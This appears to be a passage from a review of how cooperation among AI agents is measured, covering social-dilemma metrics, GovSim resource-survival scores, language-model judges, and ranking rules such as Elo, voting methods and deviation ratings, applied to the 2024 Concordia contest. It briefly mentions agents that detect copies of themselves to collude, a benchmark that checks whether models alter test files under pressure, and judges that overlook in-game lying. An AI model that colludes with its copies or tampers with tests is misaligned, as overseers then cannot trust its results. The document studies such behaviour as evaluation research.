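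Tešić and colleagues averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80% of these averages and used it to predict the rest. For most entries, the model's predictions were more accurate than using the entry's mean. They interpreted the results only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did better in scenarios that made none of the seven demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and being prosocial towards newcomers. Two entries from one successful team had estimates of 0.97 and 0.98 for acting as a visitor but only 0.42 for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have specialised in scenarios where cooperating brought no advantage, though general competence could produce the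 same pattern.

The evidence is only suggestive. Some demands appear in only a handful of scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are imprecise. This may be why the entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The model also does not account for the substrate, so if the scenarios without demands came mostly from one game, a team that was simply good at that game would get a high base chance. Finally, the data were split by blocks of episodes, so the model was partly predicting new results in scenarios it had already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting results in new scenarios.

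Smith and colleagues fixed their labels before the Concordia contest began, so the results couldn't influence the labelling. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with expected scores 10 to 20 percentage points lower. In their Measurement Layouts, which did account for the substrate, persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a simple baseline.

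It is still hard to tell which demand caused the difficulty. In the published list of labels, "coordination", "hidden information" and "social networks" all belong to a single substrate, in which friends choose a pub. If agents do badly there, any of the three demands or something else about the game could be responsible. Separating these causes would require scenarios that share a substrate but differ in only one demand.

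## What is counted as cooperation

Each match produces a record of moves and payoffs, and often of messages. Researchers summarise these records in very different ways, and every measure they use can be high for reasons that have little to do with cooperation.

### Counting moves

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, which is the number of cooperative decisions divided by the total number of decisions. It is obvious which decisions are cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the traveller's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues also used. In that game, two sellers each name a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 undercuts a partner who names 5 but is much more generous than naming 2, and a yes-or-no count can't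 show that it falls in between.

An agent that always cooperates gets the full cooperation score even if its opponent always defects, and an agent that chooses at random gets half on average. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the one-shot dilemmas, but part of its cooperation rate came from random choices. In some of its explanations, it correctly identified the move with the higher payoff whatever the other player did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

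More informative is the rate given the opponent's last move:

P(C | C) = share of cooperative moves just after the opponent cooperated

P(C | D) = share of cooperative moves just after the opponent defected

Cooperation can be reported as two rates: how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperates, and how often it cooperates after its partner defects. These rates are 1 and 0 for tit for tat, 1 and 1 for always-cooperate, and 0 and 0 for always-defect. A low first rate can be a sign of exploitation, and a high second rate can be a sign of forgiveness. In one experiment, Tewolde and colleagues gave models a new partner each round, along with that partner's record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which reciprocity does not easily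 explain.

Conditional rates can look ideal even when cooperation has broken down. If a mistake leaves two copies of tit for tat taking turns to defect, each still has a cooperation rate of 1 after the other cooperates and 0 after the other defects, although only half their moves are cooperative. When both players cooperate throughout, the record doesn't show how either would respond to a defection.

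### Adding up payoffs

An agent's own payoff is the sum of what it earns in each round, Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢₜ. The strategy that maximises this payoff depends on the opponents, and may be to exploit them or to leave them alone. In one Collaborative Cooking scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

Some evaluators compare payoffs within a match instead. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models on 22 games and reported win rates for four games of cooperation and coordination. A model wins a comparison if it outscores another model in the same match. Ties don't count as wins, so if all four players in a stag hunt cooperate and earn the same, nobody wins. In a standard public goods game, a player who contributes nothing always outscores the contributors. GPT-5-mini won 69% of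 its public goods comparisons and Gemma3-4B won none, but readers can't tell from these figures which model contributed more. He, Zhou and Sap say that the rates describe relative outcomes, not how often a group succeeds.

Social welfare is the sum of all players' returns, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. It includes harm to the opponents, which Melting Pot measures separately as the background return, but it ignores how the players divide the total. In Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, each player gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares the returns. If the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. Welfare is 20 in both cases, so it can't distinguish sharing from keeping everything.

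Equality of payoffs fills that gap. The usual formula is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

e = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here n is the number of agents, and the double sum runs over every ordered pair. If one agent gets everything, the double sum is 2(n − 1) times the total payoff, so e = 1/n. Complete exploitation scores 50% with two players and 20% with five, so equality scores from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Two players who always defect against each other score 100%. The formula can also fail in games with negative payoffs, such as Coins, because the total in the denominator can be zero.

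### Putting several games on one scale

Evaluators usually rescale payoffs before averaging them over several games. On Tewolde and colleagues' scale, mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so

rescaled payoff = (payoff − P) / (R − P) = payoff − 1

An exploiter scores 2 and its victim scores −1. An agent that never cooperates can therefore average 1, the same as an agent in a fully cooperative pair, if it exploits its opponent in half the rounds and both defect in the rest. Some published averages on this scale are above 1 and others are below 0.

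A second option sets the lowest possible payoff to 0 and the highest to 1. A third uses reference agents, as Melting Pot does with random play and the exploiter. If the opponent always cooperates, random play earns an average of 2.5 points per round, while the exploiter learns to defect and earns 3.

| What happens | Payoff | Mutual defection 0, mutual cooperation 1 | Lowest payoff 0, highest 1 | Random play 0, exploiter 1 (opponent always cooperates) |
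|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exploits the other | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Agent is the victim | 0 | −1 | 0 | – |

Mutual cooperation is scored as 1, 0.67 or −1, depending on the scale, so a reader needs to know the scale to interpret a score such as 0.67.

The choice can also change how agents rank when a score averages several games. Suppose agent A averages 1.8 points in this prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the traveller's dilemma, while agent B averages 1.4 and 4. In the traveller's dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual defection and 5 for mutual cooperation, and payoffs range from 0 to 6.

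| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Average, defection–cooperation scale | Average, lowest–highest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.8 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 1.4 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

A scores higher on one scale and B on the other. Moving the zero point changes both agents' scores equally, so only the width of the scale affects which agent scores higher. On the first scale, the width is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 3 for the traveller's dilemma, so a point in the prisoner's dilemma counts three times as much as a point in the traveller's dilemma. On the second, the widths are 3 and 6, so it counts only twice as much.

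When reference agents set the scale, its width depends on how well they play. If the exploiter barely beats random play, the scale is very narrow and that game can dominate the average. *Melting Pot 2.0* lists scenarios in seven groups of games where the exploiter did no better than random. In those scenarios, the best agent tested sets the top of the scale, so the other agents' scores fall when a stronger agent joins the comparison. Dividing by the best response's score, as some coordination benchmarks do, carries a similar risk if the estimated best response is poor.

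### Weighting rounds by the chance of reaching them

When a repeated game can end after any round, later rounds are less likely to happen. If p is the chance of another round, round t takes place with probability p to the power t − 1, and the average payoff should use these probabilities as weights:

weighted average = Σₜ pᵗ⁻¹ rₜ / Σₜ pᵗ⁻¹

Tewolde and colleagues used p = 0.8. Ending matches at random would have made some much longer than others and added noise, so they played 15 rounds in every match and weighted the rounds afterwards. Round 6 has a weight of 0.33 and round 15 has a weight of 0.04. The rounds they left out would have carried about 3.5% of the total weight, and they put the resulting error at no more than 4.2% of the payoff range.

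An equal-weight average can reverse a comparison. With the payoffs above, take one pair that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for ten, and another that defects for five and then cooperates for ten:

| Pair | Equal weights | Weights for p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates early | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Cooperates late | 1.67 | 1.30 |

A model told that the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round should prioritize the early rounds, because a typical match would be over by round five. A cooperation score that weights all rounds equally would penalize the model for playing according to those odds. Tewolde and colleagues note that some recent papers use equal weights anyway. Equal weights are appropriate when every match has the same announced length.

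### Whether a shared resource survives

In games about a common resource, researchers often measure cooperation by how long the resource lasts. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

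The sustainability threshold f(t) is the most the group can take in month t without leaving a smaller stock the next month. Because the stock doubles, this is half of it, or 50 tons when the lake is full. GovSim has six measures:

- Survival time, m, is the last month in which the stock is above 5 tons.
- Survival rate is the share of runs in which m = 12.
- Gain is each agent's total catch.
- Efficiency is the group's total catch divided by 12 × f(0) = 600 tons, with a maximum of 100%.
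- Equality is the formula given above, applied to the gains.
- Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed f(t).

Four imaginary groups show why Piatti and colleagues report all of these and argue that no single number is enough:

| Group | Survival time | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes 10 tons a month | 12 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One agent takes 50 a month, the rest nothing | 12 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
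| Each agent takes 1 ton a month | 12 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Each agent takes 20 tons in month one | 1 | 17% | 100% | 0% |

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) counts a run as cooperative if the agents keep harvesting without depleting the resource. A run can therefore count as cooperative even if one agent takes the entire harvest, or if the group harvests less in total than a group that depleted the resource.

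Over-usage is zero in all four rows because the printed formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. The published results can't have been calculated from actual catches and that limit. Groups of Llama-3-70B emptied the resource in the first month with an over-usage of 39%, but at most one agent in five (20%) can take more than 50 of 100 tons. The calculation probably used a lower limit for each agent, or the amounts agents asked for instead of their catches.

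The real results also include groups with similar scores but very different survival. Groups of GPT-3.5 and groups of Claude 3 Opus both scored 91% on equality, but the GPT-3.5 groups never lasted the full year, while the Claude 3 Opus groups did in 47% of runs. Groups of Llama-3-8B always collapsed after a month, yet their over-usage was 20%, about the same as Claude 3 Opus's 21%. One greedy agent can ruin a lake even when most individual catches stay within the limit.

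"Survival" also means different things in different papers. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), it is the average number of rounds the resource lasts, as a percentage of 12. In the original GovSim, GPT-4's groups lasted the whole year in 6.7% of runs and 3.9 months on average, so their survival would be 7% if measured as the share of runs that lasted the whole year and 33% by the *Theory of Scene* definition.

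Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents propose and vote on laws, including laws that expel members. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, and expelled members don't count as having starved. In a version where the lake can't feed all five agents, letting the models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the community a stock of savings. All eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with savings kept all five. Rehm tracks removals separately, but the success rate alone makes the two changes look equally effective.

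Merging the measures into one score hides the result on each. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives survival time, survival rate and over-usage a quarter of the weight each, and gain and equality an eighth each. Survival time and survival rate both measure how long the resource lasted, so half the score depends on that.

Survival is a group measure, so it can't identify which agents were responsible for the outcome. This hardly matters when the group is five copies of one model, but it does in a mixed group. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and equality from 94% to 72%. Any group score would count these drops against the four original agents as well as the newcomer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives one agent more power than the others, therefore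 also measures the share of the remaining pool that the dominant agent takes each round.

### Grades from a language-model judge

Free conversation has no payoff table, so researchers often ask another language model to grade it. *SOTOPIA* (2023) made this approach popular for role-played social situations, with GPT-4 as the judge. According to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), the judge gives up to 10 points each for reaching one's goal, believability, knowledge gained and financial benefit. Relationships score from −5 to 5, and keeping secrets and following social rules score from −10 to 0. The overall grade is the plain mean of the seven:

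grade = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / 7

Most of these dimensions concern the agent's own success. An agent that gets everything it wants but ruins the relationship might score 10 for its goal, 10 for money and −5 for the relationship. An agent that compromises might score 5 on each. Both total 15, so the two agents receive the same grade if their scores on the other dimensions are equal.

He and colleagues had a model grade all 4,588 of their matches this way. In the competitive games, the player with the higher payoff also got the higher grade in 92.5% of 15,501 comparisons, with ties in the grades counting as half. The transcript included the result, which weakens this agreement as support for the judge. Without the goal dimension, agreement fell to 81%. The judge didn't treat deception within a game as breaking social rules, so a player could win by lying without losing points for it.

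*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges more narrowly. It puts each model in a small team with a scripted teammate who causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Judges only label the model's messages, for instance as "complies" or "challenges", and the label determines the teammate's next line. Ordinary code then checks the final result, such as whether anyone altered a test file.

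Even when code checks the outcome, someone has to decide what earns credit. In the conflict tasks, a model gets 1 point for reaching the best deal for the team, half a point for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. A model that refused every offer would get 50%, a higher score than 17 of the 18 models tested.

### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

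κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Several recent studies have compared how judges and people assess social behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared message labels, *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared labels for deceptive acts in 48 game logs, and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared judgements of which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying.

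| Study | What the judge decides | κ, judge and people | κ, people with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | How a message responds to a teammate | 0.81 | not measured |
| *Lies We Can See* | Which deceptive acts occurred | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | Which conversation is more satisfying | 0.34 | 0.19 |

AI judges are good at recognising a defined act but do badly on matters of taste, as people do. In the satisfaction study, judges and people agreed on 59% of ratings, against roughly 38% expected by chance. The two judges called a tie in 0.6% and 7.4% of cases, compared with 22% for people, so they tended to pick a winner where people saw little difference.

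Wu and colleagues based their figure on only 40 messages. People chose the judges' label for 33 of them (82.5%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 92.5%). In two of the seven disagreements, the judges' label caused the teammate to give way, and the model then passed. Across 51,279 messages, the two main judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement ranged from 96% for taking initiative to 67% for taking over another model's work, where the meaning was often implied rather than stated.

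Both main judges were Claude models, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they favoured Claude models. They compared the two judges' labels with those of four judges from other developers and found undue leniency in 1 of 52 messages from Claude models and 6 of 128 from others. The sample could reliably reveal only a bias that affected about 19% or more of the Claude messages, so a smaller bias remains possible.

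The way researchers compare a judge with human raters can make the judge look more reliable than it is. In *NormGym* (2026), where a judge scores how well agents have understood a social norm, people agreed or strongly agreed with the judge in 70% of 300 ratings. But they had seen its score and reasons before answering, which probably influenced them. *Sentipolis* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.83 between people and judges (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) when it pools all dimensions of its social simulation, but the best single dimension reached only 0.73. Pooling can raise the figure because raters get credit for agreeing that some dimensions generally score higher than others.

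Rare behaviour is the hardest to check. Agents in the *Sentipolis* sample almost never broke social rules, so the agreement figure for that dimension was uninformative. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared a judge with five people on 1,080 turns of conversation. It found statistically significant agreement for most kinds of behaviour that occurred more than ten times. The judge therefore remains largely untested on the rarer kinds.

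## From match results to a ranking

There are several ways to turn a table of match results into a ranking, and they can produce different winners from the same table.

### Averages and Elo ratings

The simplest rule ranks agents by their mean score. It works for any number of players, and it never puts an agent below one that does worse against every line-up. However, it treats every opponent in the field as equally common, which is why always-defect fell from first place to last in the ten-round example when a second copy of tit for tat joined. It also treats a point in one scenario as worth the same as a point in another.

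Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use wins instead of points. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that agent i beats agent j:

predicted chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

After each match, both ratings move towards the result:

new rᵢ = old rᵢ + K × (result − predicted chance)

After each match, an agent's Elo rating changes by K × (result − predicted chance of winning). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, if two agents rated 1500 meet, the winner goes up to 1516 and the loser drops to 1484. An agent rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains 24 points, because its predicted chance of winning was only 24%.

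| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated agent wins |
|---|---|
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 128 | 68% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In Elo, the winner of a match gains as many points as the loser gives up, so the average rating never changes. It is the same whether every agent cooperates or every agent defects. Elo ratings can therefore show which agents did better than others, but not whether any of them did well.

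The evaluator must also decide what counts as a win. Comparing two agents' scores within one match favours defectors, as it did when Rapoport and colleagues counted wins. It is safer to have both agents play the same opponents in separate matches and award the win to whichever scores more.

### Why a cycle of wins defeats Elo

Elo rates all agents on a single scale. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C, and Elo predicts that A has a 76% chance of beating C. The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked this way. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance for every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

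Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, work out exactly when Elo can match the true win chances. For every three agents, the following sum must be zero:

log odds(A beats B) + log odds(B beats C) + log odds(C beats A) = 0

In a cycle, each agent is more likely than not to beat the next, so all three terms are positive and the sum can't be zero. Balduzzi and colleagues show what this does to predictions for three Go programs, two of them versions of AlphaGo. The ratings came from a larger set of eight programs:

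| Result | Actual frequency | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle, and the predicted favourite was then correct in every pairing.

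Elo can also mispredict win rates when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B in the field, the prediction drops to 63%, because A's and C's ratings now depend almost entirely on their close matches with B.

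Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, Elo therefore ranks the agents by total wins, so the order depends on which agents are entered, as it does with the plain mean.

### Treating scenarios as ballots

Lanctot and colleagues rank agents using voting rules. They treat each scenario as a ballot that lists the agents from best to worst. Scores from different scenarios don't need a common scale, so one game doesn't count for more than another. The drawback is that a narrow lead counts as much as a huge one.

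They illustrate this with three agents competing in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. Elo rates A and C equal because each wins six of its ten comparisons. But C beats each of the others in most events, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner.

All three of the following rules put a Condorcet winner first, but they handle the remaining cases differently:

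- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for each rival it beats on a majority of ballots and half a point for each tie. The size of the majority doesn't matter.
- **Ranked pairs** sorts the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest. It accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- **Maximal lotteries** treats the majorities as payoffs in a game. Two imaginary players each pick an agent, and the player whose agent loses the head-to-head comparison pays the other the margin. The solution is a set of probabilities for picking each agent that no other way of picking can beat on average.

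The maximal lotteries method gives only a set of winners, so Lanctot and colleagues repeat it to get a full ranking. They put every agent that the lottery gives a positive probability on the top level, remove those agents, and solve the game again for the rest. When several agents share a level, it is usually because they beat one another in a cycle.

They also tested the voting rules on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. They ranked the players on most of the games and measured how well each ranking predicted the finishing order in the others. Copeland's method did significantly better than Elo. This supports using voting rules in mixed-motive games, although players averaged only about four games each, and some voting rules did no better than Elo or did worse.

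### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps the size of each win but changes how much each opponent counts. It uses a game in which two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents and try to beat the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing mixtures. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each agent's rating is its average result against that mixture.

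If one agent is favoured to beat all the others, the mixture contains only that agent, and the others' ratings depend on how they do against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is one third of each, and all three get the same rating. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the ratings unchanged, because the two copies share scissors' third of the mixture.

Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Lanctot and colleagues object that this ignores most of the data. When they applied it to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, only four games counted. After they added a human and a random player, four games counted again, but only one of them was from the original four. On a set of eight tests for language models, most of the weight went to the only test in which GPT-4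 didn't come first.

In a cooperation benchmark, this method could base every agent's score on two or three of the hardest scenarios. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator loses control over which tasks matter, and that a small change in the data can shift the equilibrium abruptly.

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have several equilibria, with no basis for choosing among them. In the stag hunt, for example, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both equilibria, and a cooperator scores well against cooperators and poorly against defectors.

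### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium, which works for any number of players and any mix of motives. A hypothetical coordinator draws line-ups at random and tells each player which agent to use. The players know the odds, and each can either accept whatever the coordinator draws or insist on one particular agent every time. If no player would do better on average by insisting, the odds form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

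An agent's rating is what a player would gain by insisting on it:

rating of agent x = Σ σ(a) × [G(x, a₋) − G(a)]

The sum runs over all line-ups a, where σ(a) is the probability of line-up a, G(a) is the player's payoff in it, and G(x, a₋) is the player's payoff if they switch to x while the others stay the same. In an equilibrium, no rating is above zero.

Many sets of odds qualify, so the method needs a way to choose:

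1. Find the odds that make the highest rating as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the agents that are stuck at that value.
3. Lower the highest rating among the remaining agents, and repeat until every agent has a rating.

This procedure picks the equilibrium that players would lose the most by leaving. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

In the ten-round example with three programs, the coordinator draws tit for tat for both players about 40% of the time. Otherwise, it draws always-cooperate for one player and always-defect for the other, and each player is equally likely to get either program. A player who accepts the draw averages 26.98 points.

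| Player insists on | Average points | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Always-defect | 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Always-cooperate | 20.94 | −6.04 |

Deviation ratings give tit for tat and always-defect the same score, and adding more copies of tit for tat doesn't change that. The tie doesn't mean that the two are equally cooperative, because the ratings measure how good a choice an agent is for someone who wants points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they rank defecting above cooperating.

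Ties are common with this method. Marris and colleagues applied it to a benchmark of 18 language-model tasks and found four models tied for first, each strong on different tasks. The mean and Elo produced almost identical ratings, and both separated the four models. A tie fairly describes models with different strengths, but it doesn't help an organiser who needs a single winner.

Tewolde and colleagues used deviation ratings alongside the mean payoff, partly because some of the models they tested, such as Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, might behave almost identically. The two measures sometimes gave different rankings. When players could agree on binding contracts before the game, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning had a higher mean payoff (1.06) than GPT-5.2 (0.83), but GPT-5.2 ranked above it by deviation ratings, tied for first place.

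### What a copied agent does to each rule

A rule is clone invariant if adding a copy of an agent changes no agent's rating. Suppose three agents take part in nine scenarios and finish in the order A-B-C in four, B-C-A in three, and C-A-B in two. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, which is a cycle. Then a copy of C joins and ties with C in every scenario.

| Rule | Three agents | After a copy of C joins | Clone invariant |
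|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of wins, or Elo | A and B tie, then C | B, A, then both Cs | No |
| Copeland | All tie | B, both Cs, then A | No |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, then both Cs | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | A 5/9, C 3/9, B 1/9 | A 5/9, both Cs 3/9 in total, B 1/9 | Yes |
| Nash averaging, or deviation ratings | All tie | All tie | Yes |

The copy helps B under the first two rules because B now has two opponents that it beats easily. The other rules produce different orders from one another, but the copy doesn't change any of those orders.

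Clone-invariant voting rules protect the ranking against copies of the agents being ranked, but not against copies of the ballots. Suppose each opponent in the ten-round example is one ballot. Always-defect scores more than tit for tat against always-cooperate and against always-defect, so it wins by two ballots to one. Adding two more copies of tit for tat as opponents adds two ballots, and tit for tat then wins by three to two. Lanctot and colleagues see the effect of repeated ballots as an advantage, because an evaluator may want some scenarios to count for more. But in a tournament where the entrants are also the opponents, copying an entrant also adds a ballot, so copies can still change the result under a clone-invariant rule.

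### The 2024 Concordia contest

The contest that Smith and colleagues ran for language-model agents allows a comparison of several of these rules on the same entries. There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The contest had five substrates, all played in plain language:

- In Pub Coordination, friends try to meet at the same pub, although they have different favourites and a pub may be closed.
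- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose between striking and earning a day's wage, and a strike succeeds only if enough of them join.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

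Every agent ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so teams wrote only the code around the model. That code managed the agent's memory, prepared its prompts and did any calculations.

In the first stage, each agent played 14 held-out scenarios with the organisers' bots, in resident and visitor mode. The leading agents then played one another in a final. Smith and colleagues mention five finalists in some places and six in others. Their tables list the top five submissions and a baseline called rational_agent, which had come 16th, so both numbers probably refer to the same final.

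The table gives each agent's rank, with Elo ratings in brackets. "Run by run" is an experimental method that holds a separate maximal-lotteries election for each run instead of first averaging an agent's runs of the same scenario.

| Agent | First stage: Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Run by run | Final: Elo | Final: all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 (1588) | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 (1433) | 4 |
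| fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 (1538) | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 (1566) | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 (1476) | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 (1564) | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 (1561) | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 (1562) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 (1533) | 3 |
| larg_best_option | 6 (1558) | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| xaurish_v2v | 7 (1553) | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 | – | – |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 (1459) | 6 |

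### How the rule changed the line-up of the final

Only 30 Elo points separated first place from sixth in the first stage, which corresponds to a 54% chance of the leader beating the sixth-placed agent. The agent larg_best_option missed the final by four points, which corresponds to a 50.6% chance for the higher-rated agent.

The agent taehun_cgcal, which won the final, ranked from 2nd to 13th in the first stage depending on the ranking rule. If the organisers had taken the top five from the ranked-pairs table or the run-by-run table, it wouldn't have reached the final. Under Copeland or maximal lotteries, xaurish_v2v would have qualified.

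Maximal lotteries puts SSCT_super_agent, xaurish_v2v and taehun_cgcal together on the level just below the leader, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25, which suggests a cycle among them. SSCT_super_agent ranks second because it has the highest probability of the three. Copeland's method ranks it sixth because that method counts its losses to agents outside the group. The low run-by-run rank of taehun_cgcal may mean that a few very good runs raised its averages.

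The ranked-pairs results for the first stage look wrong. In the Copeland table, in2ai_megamind has 25 points, so it beat all 25 rivals head to head. Ranked pairs should then put it alone in first place, but the published ranked-pairs table has it tied with SSCT_super_agent. The scores in the ranked-pairs table also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 entrants. Copeland scores always add up to the number of pairs, but ranked-pairs scores don't have to, and in the final they don't. The first-stage table may therefore show Copeland scores from a differently prepared version of the results. If so, taehun_cgcal's eighth place is due to how the organisers processed the data rather than to the ranked-pairs rule.

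The top three agents were the strongest under every ranking method in the final, but in the first stage only in2ai_megamind was in the top three of all five tables. Smith and colleagues' statement that the three were consistently the strongest under every method is therefore true only of the final. In their tables, taehun_cgcal is fourth by Elo, fourth by maximal lotteries and joint second by Copeland, although they write that it was never in the top five during evaluation.

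Two teams tried methods like those that had worked in the Melting Pot contest. Secret_AIgent could detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They came 20th and 23rd by Elo.

### The leader that came last

In the final, in2ai_megamind dropped from first place to last, with an Elo rating 26 points below the baseline. It finished 128 points behind taehun_cgcal, which implies a 68% chance that taehun_cgcal would beat it. The first-stage ratings had implied a 53% chance that in2ai_megamind would win that pairing.

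Which agent finishes last depends partly on the use of Elo. All three voting rules put in2ai_megamind fourth in the final and the baseline last. The Copeland scores run from 5 down to 0 without a tie, so in2ai_megamind beat both SSCT_super_agent and the baseline head to head. It could still have a lower Elo rating than either if it beat them narrowly and lost heavily to the top three.

The ratings from the two stages also can't be compared directly. Both sets average 1500, but the first covers 26 agents and the second only six. The six finalists had averaged 1556 in the first stage, so their ratings had to fall by an average of 56 points when the organisers recalculated them. Relative to the finalists' average, in2ai_megamind fell from 32 points above to 67 below, and taehun_cgcal rose from 8 above to 61 above.

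Some head-to-head results also reversed, so the scale can't explain everything. The agent in2ai_megamind beat every other agent in the first stage but lost to taehun_cgcal, fluffyagent and hgyun_loss_aversion in the final.

New opponents are a plausible reason. in2ai_megamind was designed to choose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. taehun_cgcal was designed to look for common ground with the others while still considering its own profit. Looking for common ground may work better with other contestants' agents than countering them, but a single final is weak evidence for that.

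The incentives may have changed as well. The organisers had designed most groups of bots so that cooperating would be worthwhile, but nobody could do the same for a group of contestants' agents. An agent could therefore have dropped in the ranking because it faced a different kind of problem, not because it was worse at cooperating.

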